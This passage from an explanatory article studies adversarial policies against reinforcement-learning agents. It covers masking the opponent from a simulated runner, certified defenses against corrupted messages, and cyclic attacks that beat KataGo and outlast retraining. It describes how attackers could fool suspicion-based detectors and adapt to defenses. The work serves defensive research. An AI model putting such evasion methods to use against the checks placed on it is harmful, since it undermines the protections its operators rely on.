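Game theorists have proved the same result in more general forms, building on David Blackwell, who showed in the 1950s that adding noise to a signal can never help a single decision maker. Masking is an extreme case, since the signal that reaches the network no longer depends on the opponent. In *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) study players who don't know which of several games they are playing, one of whom receives a private signal about it before repeated play begins. They prove that one source of signals is better for that player than another in every such game exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, credit Pęski with fully characterizing when one information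 structure is better for a player than another in finite zero-sum games. It follows from this characterization that more information cannot hurt a player in these games.

According to Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, zero-sum games are safe from harmful information only if the players share the same beliefs about the probabilities involved. If the game is even slightly non-zero-sum, or the players' beliefs differ even slightly, a player can want to refuse information.

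### Games in which ideal players prefer not to know

In the classic example, from economics, Hirshleifer (1971) considered people who trade claims on goods that they will receive only in certain states of the world. If someone announces the true state before trading begins, some people become richer and others poorer, and it is too late to insure against the loss. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet.

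In a simple version, one farmer harvests 150 sacks in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, and another harvests the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree to share before they know the weather, each can be sure of 100 sacks. If a forecaster tells them first, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 150 or 50. For a farmer whose utility is the logarithm of the harvest, that gamble is worth the same as a certain $\sqrt{150 \times 50} \approx 87$ sacks, so each would give up as much as about 13 sacks to stop the forecast. The total harvest is the same either way, but the game isn't zero-sum in utility because both farmers dislike risk.

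Information can also hurt a player by changing what a rival does. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe two manufacturers who choose how much to produce. The price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quantities, and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the second manufacturer instead sees the first one's decision before choosing, the first can commit to producing 1/2. The second's best reply is then 1/4, which earns it only 1/16. Producing 1/3 as before would earn it even less, 1/18, so it can't credibly threaten to ignore what it has seen.

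People seem to understand that knowing less can help them. In a laboratory experiment in *Strategic Commitment to Forgo Information*, paired participants could find out for free which of two games they were about to play, and their partner was told whether they had chosen to find out. Participants recognized that declining the information could lead their partner to cooperate more.

Unlike the manufacturer, an ideal runner in You Shall Not Pass could not gain from having its view blocked, because the game has no draws and so is strictly zero-sum when measured by win rates. In Sumo, a draw can count against both wrestlers, so the general theory doesn't rule out such a gain. Nobody has shown that the trained wrestlers benefit from masking for this reason.

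### Cycles and what they mean for self-play

If better weights exist, more than 680 million steps of self-play didn't find them. Gleave and colleagues connect this to the cycle in their results: the attacker beats the seeing runner, the seeing runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the attacker. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives rock paper scissors as the classic example of such a non-transitive game.

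*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why this matters for training. Self-play repeatedly looks for an agent that beats the current one. In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat, so each step is progress. In rock paper scissors, the same procedure goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even though each new agent beats the last. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but that in other games it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit. The guarantee doesn't cover the robots because they move simultaneously.

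Playing against old versions of opponents, as the victims did, only partly guards against such circling, because those versions play only in the styles that earlier training produced. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. An agent that looks inferior may always be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. The cycle here could not be seen in matches between the released runner and the released blocker, because it also includes a blocker that lies on the floor and a runner that can't see its opponent.

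The narrow win in the cycle could be due to chance, but the evidence of non-transitivity doesn't depend on it. When the runner is masked, the ordinary blocker gains 31 points and the attacker loses 85. If each policy had a single rating, like an Elo rating in chess, masking would change only the runner's rating, so both blockers would do better or both would do worse.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game of this kind splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The same idea gives a rough measure of how large the cyclic part is here. The average of the four win rates is 53%. Averaged over both runners, the two blockers are 9.5 points above and below this figure, and averaged over both blockers, the two runners are 13.5 points above and below it. What remains is 29 points in each pairing, and it depends on who meets whom. For the attacker against the seeing runner,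 the sum is

$$86 = 53 - 9.5 + 13.5 + 29.$$

Among these four policies, the match-up matters more than either player's overall strength. A different selection of policies would give a different split.

Volodin found more cycles in You Shall Not Pass among the policies from the internship project that counted contacts between the robots. According to the code, HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*, the runners had trained against both the ordinary blocker and the new attackers. Volodin grouped policies with similar results and drew a graph with arrows from winners to losers. Runners play only blockers, so a cycle needs at least two of each.

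The graph contains cycles, but they are weak. Volodin measured the strength of a win on a linear scale from 0% for an even match to 100% for a certain win. The weakest link in the cycle scores 8%, which corresponds to winning 54% of matches, and the weakest link in the original cycle scores 6%. It takes about 625 matches for a 54% win rate to be two standard errors away from an even match, and anyone who compares many policies will find some cycles by chance. Volodin's graph is therefore weaker evidence that the game isn't transitive than the 31-point gain and 85-point loss are.

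Such a game very likely has cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proves that games with enough moves contain enormous ones. Players can use their early moves to identify themselves to each other and then win or lose on purpose, which makes any pattern of wins and losses possible. In tic-tac-toe, every such pattern among 47 strategies is possible, and Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Most of these strategies are so odd that no person would play them.

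The skill of the policies in a cycle matters more. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the strategies in a typical game form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is wide at low and middling skill and narrows toward the best play, where the outcome depends almost entirely on skill. They found this shape in nine games, none of them robot games. If it holds for You Shall Not Pass, the released runner is far from the best play, since it loses badly to a blocker that can't stop a runner that can't see it. The released runner's respectable record against the ordinary blocker it trained with shows only that this blocker was no more skilled.

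Czarnecki and colleagues also prove, for an idealized version of such games, that training can get past the cycles if each new agent has to beat every member of a sufficiently large pool. The pool needs at least as many agents as there are strategies at the lowest skill level among its members. With a smaller pool, training may keep cycling within a level. In a related approach, Balduzzi and colleagues train each new agent against a mixture of the existing ones, in proportions set by a Nash equilibrium among them. This greatly outperformed self-play in two games about dividing limited resources between several contests. Gleave and colleagues recommend such methods over self-play where they are practical.

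### Mixing seeing and masked play

The same kind of equilibrium shows how much masking could contribute if the runner used it in only some of its matches. Treat the choice of policy as a small game of its own. The runner's owner decides before each match whether to mask the runner, and the other side decides which blocker to send. The numbers are the blocker's win rates:

| | Runner sees | Runner is masked |
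|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The other side can win 86% of matches if the owner never masks the runner and 78% if the owner always does. Now let the runner see in a randomly chosen share $p$ of its matches. The two blockers' win rates, in percent, become

$$\text{ordinary: } 47p + 78(1-p) = 78 - 31p, \qquad \text{adversarial: } 86p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 85p.$$

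Seeing more often helps against the ordinary blocker and hurts against the attacker. The worst case is lowest where the two are equal:

$$78 - 31p = 1 + 85p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{77}{116} \approx 0.66.$$

A runner that sees the blocker in about 66% of its matches and plays masked in the rest holds either blocker to a win rate of about 57.4%. That is more than 20 points better than the runner's worst case if it always sees the blocker or always plays masked.

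The other side has a best mixture too. If it sends the attacker in a share $x$ of matches, it wins $47 + 39x$ percent against the seeing runner and $78 - 77x$ percent against the masked one. These are equal when $x = 31/116$, or about 27%, and its win rate is again 57.4%. Permanent masking becomes worthwhile above this same share, because at exactly this share the owner does equally well with either runner.

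The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The alternative figures of 48% and 87% for the seeing runner leave $p$ unchanged and raise the win rate to 58.1%. With the safe-rl-team's figures, the runner should see in about 80% of its matches, and either blocker wins about 56% of matches.

The mixture depends on secrecy. If the other side could find out before each match whether the runner was masked, it would send the attacker against the seeing runner and the ordinary blocker against the masked one, and win about 83% of matches. A blocker that could recognize a masked runner by its gait and change its behavior partway through a match might get some of the same advantage. Choosing at random also wastes information the runner has. A runner that could see an attack in time, and ignore its view of the opponent only then, could do better.

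The runner that Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned against both blockers does better against them than the mixture. It loses 57% of matches to the ordinary blocker, about the same as the mixture, and about 10% to the attacker, about 47 points less than the mixture. If the owner could choose among all three runners, the best mixture would leave out the masked one. It would use the original runner in about 55% of matches and the fine-tuned one in the rest, and each blocker would win about 52% of the time.

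These figures hold only for these two blockers. A randomly masked runner is still a fixed victim, so an attacker could train against it and might learn to beat the runner both with and without the mask. One existing candidate is an attacker trained against a fine-tuned runner. According to the slides by Gleave and colleagues, it beats that runner in 88% of matches and the original seeing runner in 76%. Against the randomly masked runner, it would win about 50% of all matches even if it never won when the runner was masked. It would exceed 57.4% overall if it won more than about 21% of the masked matches.

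## Hiding the opponent only in part or only sometimes

The owner could hide the opponent from the runner only when something before a match suggests that the other side has sent an attacker, rather than at random.

### Masking only on suspicion

Such an owner can make two kinds of mistake. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of matches against ordinary opponents in which the owner masks the runner for no reason. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of matches against the attacker in which the runner keeps its view. With the win rates that Gleave and colleagues measured in You Shall Not Pass, the two blockers win

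$$\text{ordinary: } 47(1-f) + 78f = 47 + 31f, \qquad \text{adversarial: } 86m + 1(1-m) = 1 + 85m$$

percent of their matches. A false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10% give 48.6% and 9.5%. The table compares this with the other ways of using the runner.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees | 47% | 86% |
| Always masked | 78% | 1% |
| Masked at random in 34% of matches | 57% | 57% |
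| Masked on suspicion, $f = 5\%$, $m = 10\%$ | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Fine-tuned against both blockers | 57% | About 10% |

Random masking is the special case in which the owner's suspicions are no better than chance, with a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.34$ and a miss rate of $m = 0.66$. Masking based on even fairly unreliable suspicions works much better. The owner needs a false-alarm rate below about 32% and a miss rate below about 11% to beat the fine-tuned runner against both blockers.

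Masking on suspicion also pays off when attackers are rare. If a share $q$ of opponents are attackers, it reduces the runner's overall losses when

$$q > \frac{31f}{31f + 85(1-m)},$$

which is about 2% for the error rates above. Permanent masking needed 27%.

These figures are calculated, and they assume the owner decides whether to mask the runner before play starts. Each of the four measured win rates comes from matches in which the runner was either masked or unmasked throughout. If the owner masked the runner partway through a match, the runner might already be stumbling, and the blocker would suddenly appear to jump back to its starting position. A victim with memory would also retain traces of what it had seen. The formula also assumes that the matches in which the owner misses the attacker are typical. If the attacker is hardest to recognize when it is most effective, 9.5% is too low.

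The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not adapt. An attacker who knows about the arrangement can try to manipulate the owner's suspicion. If it can always pass for an ordinary opponent before the match, $m$ rises to 1 and it wins 86% of the time again. An ordinary blocker can also benefit by looking suspicious, because the owner then masks the runner, and a masked runner loses to an ordinary blocker 78% of the time.

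Detecting an attacker, even perfectly, helps only if masking then works against it. Masking protected none of the safe-rl-team's kickers from its own attacker, so masking them at the right times would not have helped. The team's figures for You Shall Not Pass are more favorable. With the same error rates as before, the ordinary blocker would win 52.3% of matches and the attacker 7.5%.

### Hiding the limbs but not the position

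An ordinary blocker stops the runner by getting in its way, while the attacker wins with contorted poses. To avoid an ordinary blocker, the runner presumably needs to know its location more than the position of its limbs. This suggests a mask that hides the opponent's pose but leaves its location visible.

If the position list is the standard one, a mask could freeze the opposing humanoid's joint angles and orientation and pass on only its torso's three coordinates. By the linear calculation used earlier, showing three entries instead of 24 would cut the largest change an attacker can cause in one of the victim's torques to one eighth of its previous size.

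Nobody seems to have tested such a mask on these robots. The closest evidence is the comparison between ants and humanoids in Sumo, but their whole bodies differ as well as the number of visible entries.

Hiding only some of the entries that describe the opponent might not work well. Lim and Soh's attackers made robots freeze with only two coordinates and a count of boxes. The entries that help an agent may also be the ones an attacker can exploit. The runner that trained against both blockers lost somewhat more often to the ordinary one than it had before, and Gleave and colleagues think this suggests that the original runner may rely on features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate. For example, if a blocker's lean shows which way it is about to lunge, hiding the lean would prevent an attacker from using it to mislead the runner, but would also remove the runner's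 warning of a real lunge.

Partial masks can also make the runner see a physically impossible opponent. Suppose the mask freezes the attacker's joint angles at those of a robot standing upright with its torso at a height of 1.4 units, but leaves the torso height unmasked. If the attacker is on the floor with its torso at 0.2, the runner's input describes an opponent whose legs extend more than a unit below the floor. Freezing the height as well would fix this, but the runner would then see a standing blocker wherever the attacker is lying.

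If the agent saw the opponent's center of mass instead of its torso position, the attacker could still shift that point a little by moving its limbs, because the program would have to calculate it from the joint angles. But the center of mass condenses the whole body into three numbers, which the attacker couldn't choose independently of where its body is.

A first test could use the existing runner, with no new training. It would freeze only the opponent's joint angles in the runner's observations, then the orientation too, then the height as well, and compare these three partial masks with the full mask. Under each of the four masks, the runner would play 1,000 matches against the ordinary blocker, 1,000 against the attacker and, as a control, 1,000 against a motionless blocker, for a total of 12,000. If freezing the joint angles alone brought the attacker's win rate close to 1%, the attack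 would depend mainly on the limbs. A second test would still have to train a new attacker against the partly masked runner, since that attacker might find a way to win through position alone.

### Training with missing inputs

All these masks are applied to a network that was trained without one. A designer could instead remove the opponent's entries at random during training, so that the victim learns to play both with and without them. Training the runner this way would show how much of the masked runner's 78% loss rate against the ordinary blocker comes from not seeing the blocker and how much comes from never having trained under that condition.

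Mild hiding can even make learning easier. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attackers with an incomplete view of the game, suggests that deliberately masking a small part of an attacker's input may help early in training by simplifying what the attacker has to learn from. The finding is about attackers, so a victim's owner can't count on the same benefit, but it shows that attackers can use hiding too.

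The most precise results on missing inputs concern teams of cooperating agents that send one another messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, consider a team of $N$ agents, each of which receives $N-1$ messages at every step. An attacker can rewrite up to $C$ of the messages to one agent in any way it likes, and the agent doesn't know which ones. Their defense, the Ablated Message Ensemble, works in two phases:

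1. During training, with no attacker present, the agent receives a random selection of $k$ messages at each step and learns to act on those.
2. In use, the agent forms every possible selection of $k$ messages and computes an action from each. If it chooses among separate actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its actions are numbers, such as speeds, it takes the median.

In one of the test games, nine agents search for food, so each receives eight messages. With $k = 2$, there are $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ pairs of messages. If two messages are corrupt, $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs are clean and 13 contain at least one corrupt message.

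For numerical actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the selections to be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Here 15 is more than 14, so the condition holds. Suppose the clean pairs all propose speeds between 40 and 50, and the 13 corrupt pairs all propose 200. The 15 lowest proposals are then the clean ones. The median of 28 numbers is halfway between the 14th and the 15th, so it can't exceed 50. The corrupt pairs can move the result toward one end of the clean range, but not outside it.

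When the action is chosen by vote, the winning action needs more votes than there are pairs containing a corrupt message, in this case more than 13, so that at least one clean pair must have voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step if it knows an upper limit on $C$. If the clean pairs disagree, there may be no action with enough votes, and then the guarantee does not hold for that step.

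Sun and colleagues also extend the guarantee from single actions to total reward. With voting, if the condition holds at every step, the agent's total reward under attack is at least the worst-case reward of the agent acting on $k$ clean messages. With medians, the guaranteed reward is lower by an amount that depends on the environment. An earlier method for image classifiers guarantees each decision only with high probability, which is much weaker over a long game. If each step were safe with 99% probability, independently of the others, all 200 steps of a game would be safe only 13% of the time.

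The drawback is that the agent acts on fewer messages at once. With eight messages, two of them corrupt, $k = 3$ already fails the condition for numerical actions, because only 20 of the 56 possible selections contain no corrupt message. Smaller values of $k$ protect against more corrupt messages but leave the agent with less information when nobody is attacking. In the experiments, larger selections improved ordinary performance but also increased the damage from attacks.

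The researchers tested the method with $k = 2$ in the food game and in a simulated inventory business with ten distributors. Some of the attackers had learned through reinforcement learning to minimize the victim's reward. With one or two corrupt messages, the defended agent earned about as much as it did without an attack. An undefended agent and one trained against attackers both did far worse. They sometimes earned less than an agent that received no messages, so in those cases full masking would have been better than no defense.

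Much of the benefit may come from the training rather than the vote. When the agent followed a single random pair of messages, with no vote, it still earned much more under attack than an undefended agent. With two of eight messages corrupt, 13 of the 28 possible pairs (46%) include a corrupt one. The agent probably relied less on any one message because it had trained on only two at a time.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to the robot games. It requires most of the messages to come from honest senders and to contain overlapping information, but all 24 entries about the opponent describe a body that the attacker controls. A second camera wouldn't help, because both cameras would show the pose the attacker is really in. Treating the runner's own sensors as additional messages would put the attacker in the minority, but the only selections free of the attacker's influence would then be those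 without any entry about the opponent. An agent acting on those is blind to the opponent, so at best the guarantee would keep the runner close to how a blind runner plays.

A median would also be risky for a runner. If half of the clean selections led to actions that pass the blocker on the left and half to actions that pass on the right, the median could send the runner straight into the blocker. The method also takes the median of each of the 17 torques separately, so the resulting action could combine torques from different movements that don't fit together.

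Softer versions keep every message but limit its influence. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), each agent uses its own observations to judge how reliable a message is, and gives doubtful messages less weight in its decision. This discards less information than ignoring most messages at random, but an attacker can also try to fool the agent's judgment. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes training that spreads communication more evenly across channels. Both methods are easier to apply to a team with many sources of information than to a runner facing a single opponent.

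### Choosing what each agent sees

Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, search for the particular things that each agent should not see, instead of selecting inputs at random. Their game takes place on a graph, a network of points joined by edges. Attackers try to reach points with flags, and defenders try to get close enough to tag them. A tag removes both the defender and the attacker from the game.

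All the defenders follow one fixed rule, such as taking the shortest path to the nearest attacker. The attacking team can choose among three rules. The first takes the shortest path to a flag, the second also avoids defenders, and the third looks a few steps ahead. An attacking team that knows the defenders' rule can pick whichever of the three beats it.

The defense can't change its rule, but before the game starts it can choose a visibility profile, which assigns each defender a part of the graph. The defender acts as if nothing outside this part exists. The part must be connected and contain the defender's starting point, at least one flag and at least one attacker's starting point. The attackers always see everything, but they don't know which profile the defense has chosen.

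Random mixing of seeing and masked play was a game of this kind with only two masks. Here, two defenders on a graph of 200 points could have almost $2^{400}$ profiles, far too many to list. The researchers therefore use the Double Oracle method, which builds up a small game step by step:

1. The defense starts with one profile, full visibility, and the attacking team with one randomly chosen rule.
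2. The program estimates the average number of flags captured for each combination and calculates the best mixture for each side, which is the Nash equilibrium of this small game.
3. It looks for the profile that does best against the attackers' current mixture and for the attacking rule that does best against the defense's mixture.
4. It adds both to the game and repeats the calculation until new profiles stop helping and no new attacking rule appears.

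Finding the best attacking rule is easy because there are only three. To find a good profile, the program trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to remove points from the defenders' views one at a time. It scores each finished profile by simulating a game. The network may not find the best profile, so the result is usually an approximate equilibrium. But if the expected number of captures reaches zero, no profile could do better.

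In the smallest test, one defender faces one attacker on a 12-point graph. With full visibility, the attacker always captures the flag. The first new profile stops the attacker that keeps its distance but not the one that takes the shortest path. The next profile stops only the shortest-path attacker, and mixing profiles lowers the expected number of captures to 0.5. The program later finds two profiles that each stop both attackers, and the value of the game falls from 1 capture to 0. In one game on the 200-point graph, the value falls from 2 captures to 0.

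Those are the best cases. Over ten random starting arrangements for each row, the average number of captures, out of a possible 2, was as follows:

| Defenders' rule | Graph | Full visibility | Random profiles | Chosen profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 points | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 points | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags | 200 points | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

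Random profiles did not help, and in two of the three rows they made things worse. The chosen profiles cut captures by 38% to 54%. Some improvement is built into the method, because full visibility is always an option and the defense returns to it if nothing else works. For some starting arrangements, the program found no improvement.

The gains show how poor the original rules were. The chasing rule is flawed because it makes a defender stand still when it can't see an attacker. In the 12-point game, two of the profiles hid the attacker at the right moment, which made the defender wait in a good spot. This fits the argument that seeing less can help only a player who uses its information badly.

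However, hiding may not explain the whole effect. A defender can't move to a point hidden from its view, so a profile restricts its movement as well as its information. A profile can also hide teammates from one another and lead them to chase different attackers. Letting defenders enter the hidden points would separate these effects.

The profiles also fit the known attackers too closely. In the 200-point game, each new attacking rule became the attackers' most common choice as soon as it was added to the calculation, which suggests that the existing profiles worked badly against it. Frost and colleagues call this overfitting a critical limitation. The attackers could only choose among three rules and could not learn new ones, so a value of zero doesn't show what would happen against an attacker trained to beat the profiles.

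### Games in which the opponent's moves can't be hidden

A runner can reach the finish line without knowing where the blocker is, but a program playing the board game Go needs to see its opponent's stones. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it, so the opponent's stones determine which points are free, which groups are in danger and who is ahead. A program that couldn't see them would try to play on occupied points and wouldn't know when to defend. The masked victim's loss rate against the attacker in the switching formula would rise from 1% to something close to 100%, and masking on suspicion would be pointless.

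The observation route and the physical route also can't be separated, because each stone the attacker places changes the program's input by changing the position.

Go programs are nevertheless vulnerable to adversarial policies. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly through self-play and plays far better than any human. In the cyclic attack from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack can succeed even when KataGo searches ten million steps per move.

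The runner reacts strongly to movements that pose no physical threat, so hiding those movements from it helps. KataGo's weakness is different because it doesn't react enough to stones that do threaten it, and hiding those stones can't make it respond to them.

Defenders of Go programs therefore have to change how the program learns or how its network processes the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three such defenses, each against the original cyclic attacker and newly trained ones. The original attacker had beaten an undefended KataGo network in 97% of games.

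| Defense | Original attacker wins | New attacker wins | Computing power for the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made cyclic positions | 0% | 92% | 8% of that used for the defense |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent at most | 90% | 26% of that used to train the program |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 2.5% | 78% | Not compared |

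KataGo's developer introduced the first defense by starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions typical of the attack. This defense stopped the original attacker completely, but the researchers found new cyclic attacks. One of them won 56% of games against a May 2024 network that searched 65,536 steps per move.

They also found a different kind of attack, in which the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of games against a KataGo network that searched 512 steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing power as training the victim.

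In the second defense, the researchers alternated between training the victim and the attacker. The victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final victim could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the victim searched 65,536 steps per move. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate victims won 81% of games when the victim searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when the victim searched 4,096, so the defense made some attacks harder.

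The third defense replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness to cyclic attacks. Convolutional networks combine information from neighboring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one entirely on its own games, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. They conclude that the convolutional network isn't the cause and that self-play is a likely remaining possible cause, though they don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better.

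As with the runner, stopping a fixed attacker was easy, but every defense failed against a new one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result that calls for the same caution. Its network alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. In positions from 24 existing games by the cyclic attacker, the attack's success rate fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one. This network evidently recognizes rings better, but the games were recorded against another program, so we can't tell from them whether an attacker could adapt to the mixed network.

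KataGo has become stronger since these tests. Its project log lists powerful new networks from March and April 2026, and the project has since moved to a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that this design misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source shows whether the new networks resist cyclic attacks. The project's strength ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and such games did not expose the weakness originally.

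凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, covers a livestream in which Ke Jie, the former world number one, said that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be bad at the game. He said the player makes messy moves and the program follows along until its position slowly collapses. According to Ke, this can work even if the program starts with a nine-stone advantage, which is normally enormous. This is a player's account rather than a measured win rate, but there is firmer evidence that people can use such attacks. A member of the team behind the cyclic attack learned to play it without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also reproduce the attack on their transformer.
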